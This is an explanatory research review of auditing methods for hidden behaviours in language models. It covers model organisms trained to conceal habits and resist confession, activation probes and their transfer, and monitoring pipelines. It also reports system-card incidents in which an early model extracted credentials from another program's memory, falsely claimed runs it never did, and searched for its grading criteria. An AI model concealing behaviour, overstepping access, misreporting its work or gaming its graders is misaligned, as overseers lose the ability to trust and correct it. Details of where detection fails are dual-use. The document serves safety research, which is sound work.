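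In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that an AI investigator's success at identifying a model's hidden behaviour depends heavily on how the model was trained. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over the investigator's tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and secrecy through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and secrecy through KTO, a form of preference training that also penalised confessions.

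Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on the easiest model organisms from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on both kinds of organism trained with KTO. A researcher who tested them only on the easiest organisms would have concluded that they help.

### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

Most model organisms are made by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished chat model on data about one behaviour. The data can be conversations that demonstrate the behaviour (transcript distillation) or invented articles or reports that describe it (synthetic document fine-tuning).

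Narrow fine-tuning may produce unusual models in three ways. The loss covers only a small range of inputs, so training doesn't correct strange changes on other inputs, and emergent misalignment may be one result. The model may also represent the subject of its training too strongly, even in conversations about something else. Finally, the trained behaviour may disappear when the context changes. Frontier developers mostly train on a broad mixture of data, which should make all three problems less severe.

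These concerns don't rule out every conclusion from narrow fine-tuning. If researchers understand why an effect occurs, they may be able to predict whether other kinds of training will produce it, as the gradient argument for subliminal learning lets them do. Some deployed models are also narrowly fine-tuned, because developers let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Post-training, too, is much narrower than pre-training. A future model that schemes against its developers might represent its schemes even in unrelated conversations, and a model organism that does the same would then be a realistic test.

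### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether model organisms represent their subject too strongly. They studied 33 organisms made from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had learned to prefer cats through subliminal learning.

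They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x\big(h_j^{\text{organism}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big).$$

If fine-tuning had changed the model only on relevant texts, these averages should contain little information about the subject. To test this, the researchers used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which words the model then produces, and they also steered the organism with the averages. For the cat organism, the Patchscope words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the steered organism was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered "cozy cat coffee".

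An AI agent with these results and up to five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The traces remained readable when Minder and colleagues compared the organisms with base models, where the difference also included all of chat tuning. Ordinary chat tuning alone left little or no trace. A method that compares activations could therefore do very well on these organisms and much worse on a model that learned the same behaviour in ordinary post-training.

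Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Suppose a constant push towards cake-related activations lowers the loss by $g$ on texts about cakes and raises it by $c$ on other texts. If a share $p$ of the training texts is about cakes, the constant push lowers the average loss by $pg-(1-p)c$, while a push that applies only to cake texts lowers it by $pg$. When every training text is about cakes, $p=1$ and both lower the loss by $g$, so training does not favour the push that is limited to cake texts.

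An intervention on three small models partly supported this explanation. The researchers replaced the component of each organism's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding component from the original model. All three organisms got worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama organisms improved, as the explanation predicts. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing almost any part of that organism's activations disturbed its predictions.

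As expected, adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Adding only 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the broad subject. But the Llama organism also became less likely to accept the false facts it was meant to learn, so the traces may have weakened partly because the trained behaviour was weaker.

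### The same habit from seven training methods

A model organism that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to detect for that reason alone. AuditBench didn't control for this, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for it in *The Model Organism Lottery* by adjusting the amount of training and the learning rate until organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

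One study trained versions of OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B to have one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. It used seven training methods. Three were applied to a finished chat model: direct preference optimization (DPO), transcript distillation and training on synthetic documents. Three more were the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, added the habit during the model's original post-training. The study produced 61 models in total, including repeats of the OLMo cake models with the data in different orders and some submarine models trained on regenerated data.

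The table shows how often the OLMo organisms displayed each habit in response to 435 relevant prompts. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, organisms in the main analysis displayed it at most 1% of the time.

| Habit | Before planting | Integrated DPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

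The last row leaves out the organisms trained on synthetic documents about submarines. Szablewski and colleagues excluded them from the main results because an AI investigator could often guess their habit from ordinary responses.

They then tried four detection methods, all of which compared an organism's activations with those of a model without the habit:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. The researchers ran both models on 20 prompts unrelated to the habit, inserted the activation differences into the oracle, and asked it to describe them. An investigator model that didn't know the habit read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what it was. Accuracy is the share of guesses that judges marked correct, at the better of two layers.
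- Steering added the average activation difference to the organism's activations, and an investigator compared its responses with and without steering.
- The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation difference, which turns it into probabilities for words. The researchers added up the probabilities of words related to the habit.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change between layers.

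They also tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma, but on unrelated prompts only one of twelve organisms scored above the noise level.

The organisms differed greatly in how easy they were to detect, even when their behaviour was matched. At OLMo's last layer, for example, the logit lens assigned submarine-related words an average of 69% of the probability in the organism trained on unmixed transcripts, but only 3% in the integrated one, although both mentioned submarines in at least three quarters of their responses to military prompts.

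The ranking of training methods also varied with the habit, the detection method and sometimes the base model. Regenerating the submarine data made the habit harder to find with the logit lens and steering, even though the training method and how often the model showed the habit stayed the same. Data order had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake organisms, which were hard to detect anyway. A high score on one organism is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another with the same habit.

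### Integrated training and distillation

Integrated DPO is meant to imitate a habit that emerges during normal post-training. OLMo's developers had published their preference data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the original DPO stage after altering or adding some preference pairs so that the preferred response showed the habit. These made up less than 2.5% of the roughly 380,000 pairs. For the Italian food habit, for example, a language model rewrote the preferred response and left the rejected one unchanged. Gemma's original data weren't available, so they put its finished chat model through an extra DPO stage with OLMo's data.

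They also made 96 organisms by distillation. A teacher with the habit answered prompts, and a clean student learned to imitate the answers. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students, and vice versa, to prevent subliminal learning from affecting the result. The students also showed the habit at closely matched rates. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

| Organisms | Oracle accuracy |
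|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO organisms only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO organisms had the lowest or second-lowest detection scores, or close to it, with oracles and steering for every habit and both base models. The same was true with the logit lens, with one exception for the Italian food habit. Students distilled from an ordinary DPO organism were at least as hard to detect and took much less compute to produce. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the teacher's activations. The student learns from the teacher's ordinary responses, so it may acquire the habit without the signature.

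Distillation doesn't always have this effect. Some teachers had no special training and showed the habit only because of an instruction in their prompt. Their students were relatively easy to detect, perhaps because some of these students also showed the habit in unrelated conversations.

The low scores for integrated organisms don't show that realism makes a habit harder to find. In OLMo, integrated training used a lower learning rate than most of the other methods and spread the habit over far more data, and either could have weakened the traces it left. The habit was still artificial, since researchers wrote it into the data, and they changed only one stage of post-training. They expect habits from earlier stages to be even harder to detect but haven't tested this.

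The models had only about a billion parameters, which is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and the habits were harmless. AuditBench's results on a 70-billion-parameter model suggest that the training method still matters in larger models and for more worrying behaviours. Without matched rates, though, the results can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Why mixing in unrelated data had different effects

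Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even a little unrelated data weakened the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues mixed in far more and found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Matching the behaviour probably explains part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed as they added other text, so the planted belief could become weaker. Szablewski and colleagues kept the rate of behaviour roughly fixed, which often required more training on the habit. For instance, the OLMo cake organism trained with mixed DPO was trained on about 6,750 examples of the habit, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. This extra training could have cancelled the benefit of mixing.

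Minder and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents, whereas the Lottery study trained each of its document-trained OLMo organisms on at most 1,440 examples. Fewer examples leave weaker traces, so mixing had less to remove in the Lottery study. The two studies also used different detection methods, and only the Lottery study tried mixing with DPO and transcripts.

Matching the organisms introduced other differences between them. For the Italian food habit in OLMo, the mixed DPO organism was trained on about 128 examples of the habit and the unmixed one on 2,560, and the learning rate was ten times as high in the mixed run. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. A better test would vary the share of unrelated data and the amount of relevant data separately, then compare organisms that happen to show the habit equally often.

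### Damage unrelated to the planted behaviour

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note published by Arcadia Alignment in June 2026, reported tests of several published collections of model organisms. Almost every organism had less consistent preferences than the model it came from. Many also followed instructions less well, even when their scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

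Some organisms leaked their training data. AuditBench's documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. The smaller Qwen organisms trained on these documents mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. Judges found that 41% of a set of 300 such responses had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. When asked what had inspired a book's author, one model said it was PRISM-4's way of communicating. Such leaks make an organism too easy to detect, since a competent deceptive model would be unlikely to give itself away like this.

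Readers of the note disputed how serious the damage was. An AuditBench developer replied that the Qwen models' reasoning often broke down probably because the team had trained them without it, and that the main results used the Llama models. Another commenter argued that some of the lower scores were expected, because a model trained to flatter or to write poetically should be a worse ordinary assistant. On that view, which is also consistent with the leaks, the organisms aren't broken, but their habits are too prominent for a hard auditing test.

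Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested whether damage from training affects what detection methods find. They took 80 organisms that use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as when to buy a car, and retrained each with DPO instead of SFT. The original organisms had scored 14% below their base model on a test of chat quality, and retraining reversed much of this loss. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the organisms whose chat quality and general knowledge recovered most.

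They found a similar pattern in 19 of the Lottery organisms. Logit lens scores correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). Damage to a model may therefore make a habit harder to find with the logit lens, whereas the traces Minder and colleagues describe make it easier.

The correlation between damage and detectability didn't have a consistent direction in a third set of model organisms, which Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to make biased medical decisions. Racial bias was easier to detect in models with higher medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to detect in models with higher chat quality. All these results are correlations, so something else about the training could have changed both the damage and the detectability.

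The medical organisms also suggest ways to reduce damage. DPO preserved more medical knowledge than SFT did. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, in all six comparisons. This is a cost that Minder's recommendation to mix in unrelated data doesn't take into account. The best results came from averaging the weights of the organism and the original model,

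$$W=(1-q)W_{\text{original}}+qW_{\text{organism}}.$$

In one model trained to be biased by patients' age, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while setting it to 0.6 or less weakened the bias too much.

### What successes and failures are worth

The main argument for model organisms is that researchers know which behaviour was trained in, and nothing else substitutes well for that knowledge. Without it, they can't tell whether a method missed a behaviour or the behaviour was absent, or whether an explanation is correct or only plausible. Model organisms also allow controlled comparisons. The evidence that training methods matter comes from them, because researchers could train in the same habit in several ways.

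A second argument is that a method's failures are informative even if its successes aren't. If a method can't find a simple habit that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning, it is unlikely to find a subtler one that emerged during ordinary training. This argument assumes that the planted habit is easier to find. Readable traces and leaked training data often make it easier, but damage to the model could hide a habit that the method would have found in an undamaged one. A failure is therefore most informative when the model organism is otherwise close to its original model and some other method can find the habit.

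The choice of test case also depends on the purpose of the test. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between severe organisms, which show a behaviour strongly and reliably, and natural ones, which resemble models that might be deployed. Severe organisms are useful for testing whether a safety measure works in a bad case, even if no developer would produce such a model by accident. Researchers need natural organisms to estimate how often a detection method would succeed in practice.

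The difference in success rates has consequences for an audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden habit, and that a method with detection rate $s$ never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.1(1-s)}{1-0.1s}.$$

If the detection rate is 41.1%, the average for trained organisms, the chance falls to 6.1%. If it is 10.8%, the figure for integrated ones, the chance falls only to 9.0%, so the test provides almost no reassurance.

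### Evidence that would restore confidence

A detection method would be more credible if it worked on model organisms made from several base models and by many training methods, including integrated and distilled organisms. Szablewski and colleagues recommend matching how often the organisms show the behaviour and reporting the rates. Training versions of each organism that show the behaviour at several rates would also help, since their study can't separate the effect of a behaviour's frequency from the effect of the behaviour itself.

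Researchers should check the organisms for damage before using them. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose comparing each organism's general knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations with those of the original model. They acknowledge that developers could learn to pass these tests without making the organism any more realistic. Checks that developers hadn't trained towards would reduce this risk.

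Tests on larger models with safety-relevant behaviours, planted during pre-training or reinforcement learning as well as DPO, would address the Lottery study's main limits. They should also cover detection without a clean reference model, since auditors may not have one and the methods generally did worse without it.

The most convincing evidence would come from behaviours that nobody trained in deliberately. Developers sometimes discover an unwanted habit in a model by observing its responses. Researchers could fix a detection method in advance, then give investigators checkpoints from before and after the habit appeared, without saying which was which or what to look for. If the method succeeded about as often on many such cases as on integrated or distilled organisms, researchers could use these organisms to estimate how well it works on real models. If it succeeded much less often, even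 the hardest current organisms would be too easy for that purpose.

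## What an auditor can infer about a frontier model

An auditor of a frontier model rarely starts with findings about that model. The probe may come from an earlier checkpoint, the circuit description from a small open model, and the method's detection rate from model organisms. These other models are proxies that researchers study in place of the target. What an auditor can infer depends on how the proxy relates to the target and on which tests the auditor can run on the target itself.

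### Three kinds of proxy

The closest proxy is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. An auditor who reuses a probe or dictionary from that checkpoint is relying on direct transfer, which is plausible because the two models share an ancestor and have activation vectors of the same length. Transfer can still fail, as it did when Du and colleagues moved a refusal direction from the base version of Llama to the tuned one. To check, the auditor can run the old probe on labelled examples in the target model, train a new probe on the same examples, and compare their accuracy. The auditor should also repeat any steering or ablation experiments on the target model.

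Another developer's open model usually has different starting weights and activation vectors of a different length, so to use its probe on the target, an auditor has to fit a map between the two models' activations and test it on new prompts. An auditor with access to the target's activations may find it just as easy to build a new probe there, as Armstrong and colleagues found for refusal. The open model is then mainly a source of hypotheses about which property to look for and which method might find it. The audit relies on the same property recurring in the target, which the auditor checks by repeating the search there.

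An auditor who can only chat with the target can't do any of this, but can still use a finding from an open model to choose which prompts to try. For instance, if a harm probe in the open model responds to alarming words, the auditor could test whether the target refuses harmless questions that contain them.

An auditor who uses a model organism applies a method's success rate to the target, instead of a vector or a circuit. The rate carries over only if a fault that emerged in ordinary training leaves the same sort of trace as one that researchers planted, which is a demanding condition. The Lottery study found large differences in detectability even between organisms with the same habit. Planting a fault in a copy of the target removes the difference in the underlying model, but the fault is still artificial. A better check is to test the method on unwanted behaviours that the developer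 has already found in the target.

A single audit can depend on more than one of these steps. For example, a deception probe built on a model organism made from an earlier checkpoint has to keep working after both the later training and the change from planted to natural deception. If it had an 80% chance of working after each step, independently of the other, it would have a 64% chance of working after both.

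### What a silent probe is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the target has a hidden fault. On the proxy, a probe raises an alarm for 90% of faults and a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. The auditor runs it on the target, and it stays silent. If the probe transfers with the same error rates, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9}=\frac{0.01}{0.82}\approx1.2\%.$$

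Now suppose that the probe's direction has nothing to do with the fault in the target, and that the probe raises an alarm 10% of the time whether or not there is a fault. Silence is then equally likely in both cases, so the chance of a fault stays at 10%. If the auditor considers transfer and failure equally likely, the result is

$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(0.09)}{\tfrac12(0.82)+\tfrac12(0.90)}=\frac{0.05}{0.86}\approx5.8\%.$$

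Most of the remaining 5.8% comes from the possibility that the probe doesn't work in the target, so even a probe that made no mistakes on the proxy would only reduce the figure to 5.0%. To get it down to 2% with the original probe, the auditor would have to be about 92% sure that the probe transfers.

The silent result can't give an auditor confidence that the probe transfers. In this example, a working probe would be silent 82% of the time and a broken one 90% of the time, so silence lowers the chance that the probe transfers from 50% to 48%.

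The auditor needs cases in the target model where the probe should raise an alarm. If a working probe detects 90% of such cases and a broken one raises an alarm on 10%, each success multiplies the odds that the probe transfers by nine. Two independent successes raise the chance of transfer from 50% to about 99%. If the probe then raises no alarm on the real question, the chance of a fault falls to 1.3%.

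This is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because the auditor doesn't know whether the target has the fault at all, so cases are hard to find. As substitutes, the auditor can instruct the target to deceive someone, use past incidents, or plant the fault in a copy of the target. Success on a substitute is evidence of transfer only to faults that resemble it. For example, success on role-playing would have been poor evidence that Yoo and Skapars' deception probe could detect sandbagging.

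### What an alarm is worth

The same assumptions give the chance of a fault after an alarm.

| Does the probe transfer? | Chance of a fault after silence | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.2% | 50% |
| No | 10% | 10% |
| Equally likely either way | 5.8% | 36% |

If the chance of transfer is 50%, an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 36%. That is far from proof, but the alarm also identifies particular transcripts and a direction in the model's activations. The auditor can remove that direction in the target model and see whether the suspicious behaviour changes. If it changes for 80% of real faults and 5% of false alarms, seeing a change raises the probability of a fault from 36% to about 90%.

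Such a test measures an effect in the target, so it doesn't require the direction to mean the same thing in the proxy. The auditor has no comparable test when the probe doesn't fire. The auditor could still steer the target with the probe's direction, and if that produced the fault, the direction would at least have the expected effect there. But a different direction might be active when the fault arises naturally.

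Causal tests can also mislead, and Anthropic describes an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked an early version of the model to push a signed code change, but its environment lacked the necessary credentials. The model eventually tried to extract credentials from the memory of another running program. A feature that researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

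Steering against this feature made the model stop searching for credentials and pursue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also suppressed the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the unwanted action and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so strong activation triggers refusal. An auditor who tried only strong amplification, expecting more of the unwanted action, would have wrongly dismissed the feature. A fair test needs both positive and negative steering, several strengths, and random directions for comparison.

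### An auditing game and its replication

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams try to find the fault without being told what it is. The game tests a whole investigation instead of a single probe. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal that it did so. The interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's own activations and data, so it didn't depend on transfer from another model.

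Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the organism from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote. They then used DPO to reward exploiting the biases, whereas the original used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Finally, they used another round of DPO to train the model not to confess. The finished model also exploited biases absent from the DPO data, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

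In one case, even techniques that need no access to activations failed to transfer. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. On the Llama version, both rates fell almost to zero after the model was trained not to confess. The two organisms had nearly the same planted objective but different underlying models and training methods, and either difference could explain the failure.

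Sheshadri and colleagues then applied a dictionary from the original Llama model. The dictionary had never been trained on the organism or its documents. They ranked features by their total activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of them, feature 30277, was active where the organism exploited a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that had introduced the biases.

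This is direct transfer, since a dictionary made before the behaviour was planted contained a feature relevant to it. But the feature's meaning did not transfer. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a description made from that model would probably have taken the feature as a sign of technical content. This resembles the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

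Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team discover the objective. A blind test would give some investigators the same dictionary and the 20 top features, give others features from an unmodified model or no features, and compare the groups' success.

### Earlier checkpoints as proxies in practice

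Anthropic's system cards show that even a developer with full access to a model relies on proxies. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It analysed various early versions and warns that the behaviour it describes may not fully represent the final model. OpenAI's researchers likewise used one sparse autoencoder for several versions of GPT-4o in their work on persona features.

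Anthropic used the dictionary to monitor post-training. An automated pipeline found features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking and awareness of being evaluated. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged any where a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying clusters. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria.

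This use depends mostly on alarms, which people could check against what the model did. It gives much less information about transcripts that the pipeline did not flag. The threshold is relative, so a fault common in the calibration set could raise it enough that the pipeline would not flag that fault.

The system card also contains some of the most direct evidence about transfer in a frontier model. Anthropic cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the unwanted action and had the pre-trained and post-trained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. Researchers tried to explain these changes using the models' internal features, but the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect on behaviour did not clearly correlate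 with the change in its activity.

An auditor who has tested a feature by steering an early checkpoint can't assume that it has the same effect in the final model. Ward and colleagues found the same problem with backtracking in a distilled Llama model. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data explained a behaviour better than the features did, because it found examples that rewarded very similar behaviour.

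A probe built on the target model doesn't have to transfer between models, but it must still work on prompts unlike those used to build it. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness by contrasting made-up prompts that announced a test with matching prompts that didn't. On transcripts from behavioural audits, the probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with a second method, similar to the activation oracles in the Lottery study. The second method can produce false details, so it isn't a reliable standard either. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but it doesn't show how many cases were missed.

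By September 2026 Anthropic had changed tools. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude investigator equipped with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. The investigator examined transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, looking for places where the model's internal representations differed from what the model wrote. Most of the transcripts, and all the activations in the published analysis, came from an early snapshot.

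An auditor can trust an explanation more if something outside the model confirms it. In one transcript, the model reported that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", and the explanations described a simulation that it never ran. The session had no tools for running code, so an auditor can confirm from the transcript that the report was false. In another transcript, the model handled a long emotional support conversation well, while the explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, and no comparable record could show whether the explanations were right.

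The investigator examined transcripts already flagged as suspicious, so it could help explain known problems but was poorly suited to finding faults that behavioural monitoring had missed. Anthropic found no indicators of significant misalignment in this analysis, but that finding is better evidence about the flagged cases than about the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Arguing from earlier models

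A risk assessment can also treat whole models as proxies for their successors. Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 applied to future models within a specified scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several proxies to argue that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Its four supporting claims concern earlier Anthropic models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the training the covered models received, and the alignment assessment of those models. The report concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each claim.

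Whether these pieces of evidence justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Two checks that each miss a fault 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they have the same blind spot. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the methods would have revealed misalignment in those models. If Anthropic assessed old and new models with similar methods, a kind of fault those methods can't detect could undermine both claims. The limitations listed in the report include sudden changes in behaviour with scale, which would weaken inferences from earlier models, and more evaluation awareness than expected, which would weaken tests of the current ones.

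In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That is a sensible response to tests that mostly found nothing and have unknown detection rates. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on a misalignment probe working in the target model, but it weakens as models become more capable.

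Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess its reasoning, but they could not run a probe on the models or check whether a probe transferred between them.

### Do outside auditors need the weights?

The tests described above determine what access an auditor needs. Running a probe or fitting a map requires reading the target model's activations, and a causal test requires changing them. Planting a known fault requires a copy that the auditor can train. Methods that compare activations also need an earlier checkpoint as a reference. An auditor with only a chat interface can test predictions about behaviour but can't establish that any internal finding transfers.

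*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. If so, outsiders who see only a model's text will be at a growing disadvantage compared with the developer.

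Private evidence has also influenced outside judgements. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public Risk Report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither case involved access to weights, so they support giving auditors internal information more than giving them the model.

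The main argument against giving auditors a model's weights is security, because every extra copy could be stolen, and someone with the weights could train away the model's safeguards. But many tests don't require a copy outside the company. The developer could run the auditor's code on its own machines and return the scores. The auditor would choose the prompts and keep secret which ones contain known faults. The auditor would have to trust that the developer had used the right model, but could compare some of its outputs with those of the public version.

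Access to a model's weights isn't enough to settle the question either. Anthropic's researchers had that access and struggled to trace changes in behaviour to particular features, though searching the training data sometimes worked. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter activations also didn't always help. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful system might try to undermine human control, and worries that discussion of "auditing" has got ahead of the science. On this view, publishing more evidence for other researchers to examine may be as valuable as giving one auditor deeper access.

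In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, and giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's. The access would cover training processes as well as finished models. This could let an auditor test a probe at several checkpoints and see the training data, both of which are more useful for judging transfer than a single set of final weights.

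Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Technical access wouldn't answer these objections, because they concern independence.

The right to publish affects what readers can infer from an audit, just as a probe's detection rate affects what an auditor can infer when the probe detects nothing. If a developer can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look reassuring even when the models are not. Anthropic could veto the October review, although it made no redactions. For the November review, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly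 on it.
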